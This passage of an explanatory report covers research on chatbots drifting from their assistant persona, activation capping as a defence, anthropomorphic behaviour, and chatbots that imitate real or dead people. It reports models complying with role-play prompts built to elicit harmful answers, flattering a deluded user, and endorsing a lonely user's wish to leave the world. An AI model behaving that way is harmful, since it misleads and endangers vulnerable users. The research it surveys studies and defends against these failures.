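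Moving a model's internal activity along the axis also changes what it writes. When the researchers told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said it was a language model developed in China. When they pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. When they pushed Llama and Gemma even further, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose.

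#### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and gave the model under test no system prompt. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held across all three models tested and all three that played the user.

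Messages that asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models in their usual character. The models moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress, demanded that the models describe their own experience, or asked them to write in a particular author's voice.

A model's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide under the model's own momentum. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position after it, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of illegal financial information because the first message told it to. Ordinary questions about how to invest brought it back towards the assistant end, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

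This makes the user's messages especially important. A chat can keep moving away from the assistant role because each reply encourages a more intimate or more extreme message, even if the model would return to that role as soon as the user asked for a checklist. The experiment cannot show how often real users behave this way. The researchers gave the simulated users backstories and subjects in advance, which may account for some of the drift.

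The team combined 2,750 opening exchanges, in which the model played various roles, with 440 harmful requests. Models rarely complied when they were near the assistant end and complied more often when they were further away, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Moving away from the assistant end is not harmful in itself, however, because the role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

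#### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then tried to stop models from leaving their usual range, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, the software applies this rule to the model's activity:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The model's current activity is h, the axis is v (scaled to length one), and the position on the axis is h·v. The lowest permitted position is τ. If τ is 5 and the position is 8, the software changes nothing. If the position is 3, the software adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. The team set τ near the assistant's typical position.

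The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without capping, the three models in the study gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89% of such prompts, so even a 60% reduction would leave harmful answers to at least 26%.

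The prompts were also deliberate attacks, so the result is weak evidence about a long chat with someone in distress. The researchers had only a few case studies of such chats. In one, a simulated user who believed they were uncovering a new form of AI consciousness mentioned that their relatives were worried, and Qwen still told them they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama came to act as a lonely user's companion and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

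For these comparisons, the team replayed the same user messages to the capped model. This keeps the comparison simple, but it means the simulated user was answering replies that the capped model never gave. A real user might have calmed down after a more cautious reply, or might have pushed harder. The ability tests also left out fiction. A limit that keeps a model close to its assistant persona could make it worse at writing a villain, and a company selling AI companions would have to find the normal range for its own characters before using such a limit.

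The three models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and none reasoned before answering. A company that rents its model generally cannot use capping or persona vectors.

### Human-like behaviour after the first reply

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) counted 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood, which a position on the Assistant Axis does not count directly. The behaviours fall into four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as empathy and validation.

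The team wrote 120 questions meant to draw out these behaviours, such as one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity, and adapted each to eight situations, giving 960 opening messages. A model simulating the user continued each conversation for five turns with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024. Three models, including the Claude 3.5 Sonnet under test, labelled the 19,200 replies, and a behaviour counted as present if two of them agreed.

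All four chatbots had similar profiles. They validated the user and used first-person pronouns in more than half of their replies, and they behaved in human-like ways most often in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth replies, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed each of those behaviours in at least half of the conversations where it occurred. This pattern could arise even if chatbots do not become more human-like as they talk, because a rare behaviour that was equally likely in every reply would first appear in the last four of the five replies about four fifths of the time. However, the researchers wrote the opening messages to provoke human-like answers, which should have produced more first appearances at the start.

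In their second analysis, which bears more directly on the loop, a reply was more likely to contain a human-like behaviour when the previous reply had contained one. The pattern was strongest for the rarer behaviours, which were claims about inner states and about having a body. If a chatbot has just described its nervousness at parties, the conversation now describes a speaker with a body and a social life, and a consistent continuation will keep both. But the subject of the conversation could also explain part of the pattern, because a user who keeps asking about the chatbot's childhood repeatedly prompts it to invent one.

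An invented example shows how much a single-turn test can miss. Suppose a chatbot claims a feeling in 2% of replies when its previous reply did not, and in 60% when its previous reply did. A test of opening replies would find a rate of 2%. Over a long chat, the share of replies containing a claim would approach 5%, which is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40), where 0.40 is the chance that the chatbot stops after making a claim. However, 64% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one claim, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.64, and an assessor needs this figure to estimate how many users will meet the behaviour.

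To check whether their counts of these behaviours matched people's impressions, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini prompted to show either many or few of them. People rated the version with many 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the version with few 3.25. The test can therefore help a developer predict how human-like a chatbot will seem. However, its five-turn conversations are very short compared with months of messages on a companion app, and the published results come from one type of simulated user. The released software allows longer conversations and other kinds of user.

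### OpenAI's figures on distress and attachment

OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations are a weakness. Its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* lists stronger safeguards in long conversations among its planned improvements. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that the company had found its safeguards less effective in longer interactions, and that it said an updated GPT-5 maintained them better. The reported weakening is plausible given the rest of the evidence, since instructions can lose influence and users' messages can lead a model away from its trained character. But OpenAI's claim of improvement rests on its own tests.

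In October 2025, OpenAI also published estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of distress or attachment in a given week. Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives OpenAI's scores for how often GPT-5 replied as the company wanted, before and after the update.

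| Signs in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Desired replies, earlier GPT-5 | Desired replies, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of the company's standards became 65 to 80% less common, and attributes the improvement to work with more than 170 mental health experts.

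The weekly estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare, a problem OpenAI itself raised, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would then wrongly flag about 1,000 people, more than the 700 who do show signs. OpenAI can correct for such errors by checking samples, but small changes in the software or the definitions could still change the estimate a lot.

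The estimates also do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people may bring a crisis to a chatbot just as they bring one to a search engine. Attachment to ChatGPT is different because it cannot exist without the product, though it can have many causes. The scores for desired replies come from automated tests in which OpenAI defined the right behaviour and measured its own model against it. The test conversations may not resemble real ones, so multiplying the 9% rate of unwanted replies about suicide by 1.2 million people would not give the number of people harmed.

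These figures are a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. The company has also worked on what it calls safety summaries, for risks whose signs are spread across many messages. OpenAI says that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. So far, the work covers only self-harm and harm to others. It doesn't cover growing attachment, which also develops across many messages and is harder to detect because it can look like ordinary enthusiasm for a product.

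### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to test whether a chatbot's design affects its users. Surveys and chat records cannot show this, because people choose what to use. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

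The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, though the conditions did change how both the people and the chatbot talked. An earlier summary by the MIT Media Lab associated brief use of voice with better wellbeing and prolonged daily use of voice with worse outcomes. Even in that summary, the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

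People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers did not assign how much people used it. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both could happen, each reinforcing the other over weeks.

The trial does not prove that design makes no difference. Each of its nine combinations had about 109 people on average, so it could easily have missed small effects. Everyone was told to chat daily with the same general assistant, and none of the designs was a companion built to win its users' affection. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a separate trial in which some participants used a companion for at least ten minutes a day over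 three weeks, while others played word games instead. It found no significant effects on loneliness or social health, though the companion's users had a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT study, did find an effect of the assigned condition, but on a different outcome. The outcome was whether participants said they would choose to talk to an AI, a human, or both about personal issues.

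| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After the researchers adjusted for noticeable differences between the groups at the start, the shift towards AI was significantly larger in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. The shift away from humans was significantly larger only in the personal group. The open-ended result is more relevant to ordinary products, because nobody told those participants to discuss their feelings, and only about 10% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support.

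These results come from a questionnaire, so participants may not have changed whom they turned to in practice. If they did, there would be a slower feedback loop across conversations in addition to the one within each conversation. People who had talked to a chatbot about one personal problem would be more willing to talk to it about the next, and personal messages are among those that move a model away from its assistant persona.

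Shi and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings, and if they had often shared problems. These two behaviours encourage each other, so the analysis cannot separate the developer's contribution from the user's. Separating them would require an experiment that assigns some people to a version that validates less but is otherwise unchanged.

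### What the user's contribution changes for the developer

Developers can't fully predict how a conversation will develop, because the user also shapes it. They can't know in advance, for example, that a particular person will respond to a sympathetic reply by withdrawing from friends, or exactly what the model will write next. Users' expectations also change how similar replies affect them. In two further experiments by Shi and colleagues, people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Among participants assigned to the AI, those who had wanted it rated it as more empathetic than those who had wanted a human did, although an automated check found no difference in empathy between its replies to the two groups.

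A developer can foresee patterns across many users. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, so messages from such people are a normal input to its product. Flirtation is likewise a normal input to a companion app. Before release, a company can simulate long conversations with these kinds of users and see where they lead, even though it cannot simulate any particular customer.

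How much a user's choices count also depends on the user's intent. Lu and colleagues distinguish users who attack the model with a single prompt, users who escalate slowly, and conversations that go wrong through ordinary content. Someone who writes a prompt to get around a safeguard has chosen much of the result, though the developer still determines how easily the safeguard fails. A person who confides in a chatbot about a trauma has not misused it. The lawsuits over users' deaths depend partly on this difference.

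Users and developers also have different ways to change the course of a conversation. A user who notices something wrong can stop typing or start a new chat, but she sees only her own conversation. Participants in the Day study misjudged where the chatbot's behaviour came from even though they knew they were in an experiment. The developer can compare thousands of conversations, limit their length, clear the memory or send a worrying chat to a different model. Some of these measures require software to monitor private conversations, and that intrusion on users' privacy is a reason not to demand every possible check.

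Developers should not be held responsible for every reply that departs from the assistant persona. A novelist who asks for a bitter narrator wants the model to leave its usual character, and in Lu and colleagues' data such requests moved models in the same direction as emotional disclosures did. An assessor therefore has to judge where a conversation ended up and what the person wanted from it, not just how far the model moved from its default.

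Shi and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot detects an emotional conversation, it could encourage the user to contact other people as well. They have not tested this. This encouragement would become part of the conversation, and a user who has just written that nobody else listens might take it as a rejection.

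## Systems that imitate particular people or groups

A chatbot that imitates a real person affects that person as well as its users, whereas a companion chatbot with an invented character mainly affects its users. The person imitated may never see the conversations or even know that the chatbot exists. The developer therefore has extra decisions to make, starting with whose permission to ask.

Olteanu and colleagues wrote their framework to help developers notice such decisions. It starts with the target, meaning the person or group being imitated, and the characteristics that the system copies. These characteristics can be form, such as a face, voice or writing style, or content, meaning what the target would say or do. The developer also decides how faithful and complete the imitation should be. A program that predicts a woman's survey answers and a program that attends meetings with her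 face and voice both imitate her, but only the second might convince her bank that it is her.

The framework also classifies systems by the purpose of the imitation. Some systems are built for conversation, for an audience or for research, while others replace the people they imitate. Replacement can relieve people of dangerous or tedious work, substitute for them at their own request, or displace them to their detriment. For example, a system that imitates a translator's style would substitute for her if she commissioned it to handle routine letters, but would displace her if her client commissioned it to avoid paying her.

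Olteanu and colleagues describe five degrees of control over an imitation. A person with no control cannot influence it, like someone who discovers a deepfake of himself online. People the developer consults can express preferences at particular points, and people it includes can do so throughout the project, but somebody else decides. A person "in control" makes some of the decisions at particular points. Only a person with ownership can make any decision at any time. The degree can differ from one decision to the next. For example, an actor might approve a digital copy of herself for an extra film scene but be unable to keep it out of a political advertisement.

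Their main argument is that developers have more alternatives than they may realise, and they hope the framework will show when something is "actually a choice, not a necessity". The variety of existing systems supports this. But the framework is deliberately limited to what developers intend and excludes what systems can do. It therefore lists fidelity as a design choice alongside matters such as consent, although developers can require consent but cannot guarantee that an imitation will be faithful.

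### What the developer can settle

A company that builds imitations directly controls whom it agrees to imitate, whether it requires that person's consent, who can log in and which functions the product has. For instance, it can leave out voice copying or prevent the system from sending messages. It has less control over how people use the output. It can forbid fraud in its terms of service, but a user can still copy a convincing message and send it to somebody else.

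The developer only partly controls how accurate the imitation is, what it says in new situations and how it ages. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitated the paper's lead author. He collected 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, took a personality test, described his own writing style and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, along with the other material. The team also chose the typing speed, 40 words per minute.

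The team did not choose the replies. If the archive contained nothing like the current subject, the model had to infer a reply from the autobiography and the personality scores. The imitation would also have kept the opinions the man held when his messages stopped in 2024, unless he supplied newer messages. Nobody can now rerun the system to check it, because the team destroyed the processed messages as planned and the version of Gemini they used is deprecated.

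The project also shows the limits of one person's consent. The lead author agreed to be imitated, but he had sent only 38.9% of the messages, and the archive covered 2,949 other people. He replaced their names with codes, removed sensitive conversations and let no other researcher read the messages. These precautions were sensible, but he could not consent on the other people's behalf. A company that asks permission only from the person being imitated would likewise leave out the other people in the data.

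### How accurately models imitate individuals

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, and a model then used the transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answers.

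The original version reported a score of 85%, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The score is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, not the share of answers the model got right. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions when asked again, and the model matches 68% of all her answers, the model scores 85%.

A late-2026 revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The last column of the table shows each average divided by the participants' own 79.5%.

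| How the answer was predicted | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model told only demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

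A score of 85% on the relative measure is only 10 points higher than that of a method that gives everyone the same answer. Still, the interviews and surveys clearly helped. With both, the model agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, based on no particular person, 64% of the time. With demographic facts alone, it agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person.

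The interviews might have contained the answers to the survey questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with other material. They estimate that the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The extra material did not help the model predict how people behaved in economic games with real money, where the model did no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

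Peng and colleagues got weaker results when they asked about less familiar topics. They tested digital twins, models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins and their human counterparts took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The researchers calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one, so a twin that answered 6 when its human answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models told only demographic facts, 0.734 for models told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

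The twins were somewhat better at ranking people than models that had only demographic facts. The correlation between their answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for those models (1 would be perfect). But the twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when their human counterparts did not. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

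#### Matching the average and matching the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a high score can hide a poor likeness. They split every answer into two parts:

person's answer = average answer to the question + person's deviation from that average

Suppose four people answer 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale. A model that answers 4 for everyone matches the group average but is wrong by an average of 2 points per person. A model that answers 7, 5, 3 and 1 matches both the average and the spread but is wrong by an average of 4 points per person. The second model might satisfy someone studying the group, even though it assigns each person someone else's answer. To find out whether a model has captured the individuals, a tester has to check whether it predicts how each person differs from the group average.

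Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained only 1.8 to 10.8% of the variation in those deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher in all four. People's inconsistency does not explain most of the failure, because about 61% of the variation was stable in the dataset with repeated questions. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

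Fine-tuning could make the problem harder to detect. In one dataset, it widened the spread of a model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how individuals differed on particular questions. A developer who checked only the spread would have thought the imitations had improved. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes from personality questionnaires that a low average error does not prove that a model imitates an individual accurately.

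These findings are less encouraging than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the tests differed. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which their interviews and surveys had covered. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the model also did far better on questions about policies than on most others. Claude Opus 5.5 may be better at imitation too, but nobody has yet tested it on the studies that Peng and colleagues used. An assessor should therefore ask how closely a product's intended use matches the material used to build the imitation. A twin built from political interviews might predict a person's vote reasonably well but still give poor advice in that person's name.

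### Groups and stereotypes

Predicting how groups differ is easier than predicting individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 82.9% of the time, and Opus 5.5 did so 80.9% of the time. This was a modest advantage over an ordinary statistical model based on demographic facts, which was right 76.8% of the time.

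A model can get the direction right and still caricature the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. They asked members of each group to answer as themselves and outsiders to imitate them, then measured which set of answers the models' output resembled more. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked for such a person's views on immigration, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

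Wang and colleagues trace this misportrayal to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see. Wang and colleagues also argue that models portray groups as more uniform than they are, because training rewards the most likely wording and so discourages less common views. Developers can use names associated with a group instead of the group's label, or make the model's choice of words more random. Both methods reduced the problems but did not remove them.

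Newer models still make groups too uniform. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, its answers were 70% as spread out as the human participants' answers. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.57, against 0.26 among the real participants, so the simulated conservatives and liberals were much more predictable than real ones. Giving the model interviews and survey answers reduced both distortions by more than half. Pew Research Center says AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

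Consent is harder to define for a group, because no individual can give permission for everyone who shares an identity. A developer can consult members of the group, but it still decides whom to ask and what to do if they disagree. The problem remains when the character is fictional. Olteanu and colleagues cite "Grandpa Brian", a Meta account that presented itself as a retired African-American entrepreneur. Meta later took down some of its AI accounts after users called them creepy, inaccurate and disrespectful.

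### Why greater accuracy can increase harm

Developers may try to make an imitation more accurate to avoid misrepresenting its target, but Olteanu and colleagues point out that a faithful copy raises other risks, such as impersonation and the loss of a person's livelihood, especially when the target has little control over the copy. For example, an artist may lose work to a system that copies her style well.

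Wellyanto and colleagues tested how well their system could pass for the lead author. His friends and colleagues each chatted with two hidden partners and had to decide which was really him. When the choice was between the system and a friend imitating him, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When he took part himself, they picked the system over him in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study does not prove that the system imitated him better than his friends did. But even in games with only human players, people identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, so an impersonator may not need a perfect copy. However, the rules excluded personal questions, such as what someone gave you for your birthday, which a suspicious friend could ask in real life.

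Limiting how much personal data a system receives may do little to prevent it from imitating someone. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, the share of survey answers their model matched fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That test concerned opinions, though, and copying someone's style well enough to fool a friend may take more data.

Accurate imitations of a group raise the risk that they will be used in place of its members. If a simulated survey of disabled people matched a real one, a company might stop asking disabled people, who would then lose a chance to raise issues the company had not considered. Wang and colleagues therefore object to replacing people even with accurate simulations. Pew likewise regards asking real people as a central purpose of polling.

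An assessor should consider the harms of an inaccurate imitation and an accurate one separately, since they may fall on different people. In either case, a company can limit who has access to the system, label its output and prevent it from sending messages or spending money.

### A chatbot that imitates a dead relative

In an invented case, Rosa has died, and her daughter Ana uploads eight years of family messages and some voice recordings to a company that makes memorial chatbots. The company's chatbot, which runs on a model rented from another firm, writes and speaks as Rosa.

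Rosa's privacy and reputation are at stake even though she is dead. Ana may find comfort in the chatbot, or may find it hard to stop using it. Her brother Luis never wanted it, and his children may come across it. The archive also contains messages from friends who wrote to Rosa in confidence. If a stranger got into the account, Rosa's old neighbours might receive a call in her voice asking for money.

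*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) lists seven design choices for imitations of the dead, including who creates them, whether they have a body and when their knowledge stops. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) reports that concerns centre on systems that act as the dead person. The company could instead offer a chatbot that talks about Rosa and quotes her letters. The table lists this and other decisions.

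| Decision | Who makes it | Workable alternative | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate Rosa | Ana asks and the company accepts | Require permission that Rosa gave while alive | Whether she foresaw this use |
| Use the whole archive | Ana uploads it and the company accepts | Use only what Rosa wrote, unless the others agree | What her own messages reveal about them |
| Speak as Rosa | The company | Speak about her and quote her | Whether Ana treats it as her mother anyway |
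| Copy her voice | The company offers it and Ana turns it on | Offer text only | How strongly Ana responds to the voice |
| Learn from new chats | The company | Stop at Rosa's death | How the character changes or becomes dated |
| Give relatives access | Ana, within the company's settings | Ask Luis first, and keep the children out | How each relative reacts |
| Send messages for her | The company | Leave the function out | What it would write |
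| Close the service | The company or Ana | Agree on an ending and deletion in advance | Whether Ana grieves a second time |

The firm that supplies the model could also have changed the outcome by forbidding imitations of real people without proof of permission. Luis could have changed very little, because nobody consulted him. Rosa could have controlled some decisions by leaving instructions. But she could not have ownership in the framework's sense after her death, because ownership includes being able to change one's mind.

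Nobody in the table decides what the chatbot says when Ana asks whether her mother would have approved of her divorce. If Rosa never wrote about divorce, the model will infer an answer from her other messages and from what mothers of her age and background tend to say in its training text. Ana may take the result as her mother's judgement. The company can instruct the chatbot to say it doesn't know, but has only partial control over whether it does.

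Testing is also harder than with a living person, because Rosa cannot answer questions. Park and colleagues could compare their simulations with people's actual answers. The company could withhold some of Rosa's real messages and check whether the chatbot predicts them, but this would test only situations she had already faced. Luis might say his mother would never have talked like that, and Ana might disagree.

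Imitating Rosa carries risks whether or not the chatbot learns from new chats. If it stops learning at her death, it will know nothing about a grandchild born later unless somebody tells it. Replika has acknowledged that people tend to reward replies that agree with them, so a chatbot that learns from Ana's ratings may gradually become the mother Ana would like to hear from. Ana might welcome the change, but it would make the imitation of Rosa less faithful.

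### Characters that users make

On a platform for user-made characters, the company supplies the tool and users choose whom to imitate. The man in the playground scene on Character.AI came from a book, but users can also choose real people. Olteanu and colleagues cite chatbots that imitate school shooters and their victims. Unless somebody asked the victims' families, they had no control over those characters in the framework's sense.

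The user chooses the person to imitate and writes the character's description, but the platform decides what the tool allows. It can ban characters based on real people, refuse uploaded voices without proof of consent, keep new characters private by default and remove characters when someone complains. The platform has to make these design choices even when a user writes the character.

A ban on imitating real people would be hard to enforce. A filter can catch the names of celebrities, but not a character called Sam whom a user has modelled closely on a former girlfriend. She might be the only person who would recognise herself, and if the character is private she will never see it, so a complaints procedure would not help her. A consent check on uploaded photographs and recordings would help more, but it would miss a written description. The user could also paste the same description into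 a general assistant, which already writes like a person by default.

A platform therefore cannot prevent every private imitation, but it has much more control over which ones reach other people. If Sam's creator publishes the character, the platform hosts it and may recommend it to thousands of strangers. The platform could have a person review any character that appears to depict a real individual before recommending it. Reviewers would sometimes be wrong, and the former girlfriend would still depend on one of them to notice that Sam depicts a real person.

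## Commercial pressure, model updates and companies that build on others' models

A platform that recommends user-made characters without checking them might say that it cannot review so many, when often the real reason would be that reviewers cost more than it wants to pay. The product is the same either way, but an assessor should respond differently. The assessor has to plan for a behaviour that no known method prevents, but can ask a company why it rejected a method it knows about.

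A company may have a good reason not to detect a problem. For example, it might decide against software that scans private chats for signs of attachment because its users would hate being watched. But it should say that it chose privacy over detection, not that detection was impossible.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

A company can prevent almost any chatbot behaviour by not offering the chatbot. When it says it "cannot" prevent something, it therefore usually means that it cannot do so within a certain budget, by a certain date, or without giving up some other feature, and these limits are often the company's own choices.

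The best evidence of unwillingness is a record showing that a company considered a workable alternative, estimated its cost and rejected it. Companies rarely publish such records, so outsiders usually have to rely on less direct evidence.

| Question | Suggests that the company could not | Suggests that it chose not to |
|---|---|---|
| Did it consider an alternative? | It tried one and the behaviour continued | It estimated the cost and rejected the idea |
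| Do similar products avoid the behaviour? | None do, even where the owners have tried | At least one does, with similar resources |
| Does the company prevent it anywhere? | Its methods fail for all users | It prevents it for some users or in some countries |
| What happened after public criticism? | The behaviour continued despite serious work | The company stopped it within days |
| Did it test for the behaviour? | It ran reasonable tests, which missed it | It knew of the risk and ran no test |

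Any of these signs can mislead. A rival may avoid a behaviour because it serves different customers, and a company that stops something overnight may have used a crude ban that also blocks harmless conversations. A company that never looked for an alternative is harder to classify, because it has neither failed nor refused. But it can no longer easily say that it had nothing to try, because some alternatives are now public. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a standard from the engineering body IEEE with 29 recommendations for systems that imitate empathy, such as detecting early signs of dependency and reminding users during long sessions that the system does not feel. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, and nobody has shown that all 29 recommendations work.

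When a company doesn't address a risk, it is often both partly unable and partly unwilling to do so. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Thirteen said agents were too new for mature safeguards to exist. But 22 said safeguards added engineering costs, 12 said they could make an agent perform worse, 10 said they competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. One developer had put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust, saying this was "much longer along the road map, not right now". That team had identified the risk and chosen to work on it later.

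Agents and companions create different commercial incentives, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder annoys the paying customer, while a companion that is hard to leave may bring in more money. The interviews were also limited to people at one company who had already worked on risks, so the counts cannot show how common these pressures are elsewhere.

### When users want the behaviour back

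Sometimes a company removes a behaviour and then restores it because users object. After Replika ended erotic role-play in February 2023, users reported reactions resembling grief (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). In March, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February but not for newer users. The company could evidently control access by account, so its later policy towards each group was a design choice.

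The compromise made some sense, because withdrawing the feature was hurting existing users whom the company had encouraged to get attached, while new users had no relationship to lose. But it also left the behaviour in place for the users most likely to depend on it.

OpenAI reversed a similar decision much faster. It withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within about a day after users protested, but only for paying customers. Free users could have been just as attached to the model, so users' distress alone does not explain who got it back. The reason may have been revenue, or the cost of running an additional model for hundreds of millions of people.

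OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so user demand had delayed the withdrawal but not made it impossible. "Our users would not let us" described what OpenAI was willing to tolerate the previous August.

#### Why attachment makes a release hard to reverse

A company that cancels a romantic feature before launch loses its development work and some expected sales. A year after launch, some users have named the character, told it things they have told nobody else, and exchanged thousands of messages with it. Switching the feature off then hurts those users and loses the company subscriptions, but leaving it on may deepen their dependence.

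Suppose an app has 100,000 users, nobody joins or leaves, and each month 2% of those not yet attached to a certain feature become strongly attached to it. If the company removes the feature after one month, it will upset about 2,000 people. After a year, it will upset about 21,500, since 1 − 0.98¹² is roughly 0.215. Removing the feature would be equally easy technically at either point.

A developer that is unsure about a feature such as romance can therefore keep more options open by launching without it, because adding it later is easy but removing it may harm people. The developer could also run a short trial with a fixed end date, although some participants might become attached before it ended. Makers of general-purpose assistants need the same caution. In a 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, McStay and a colleague found that 78% reported using ChatGPT for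 companionship, so changing a general assistant can cause this kind of loss even if its maker never sold it as a companion.

### Choices that look like accidents

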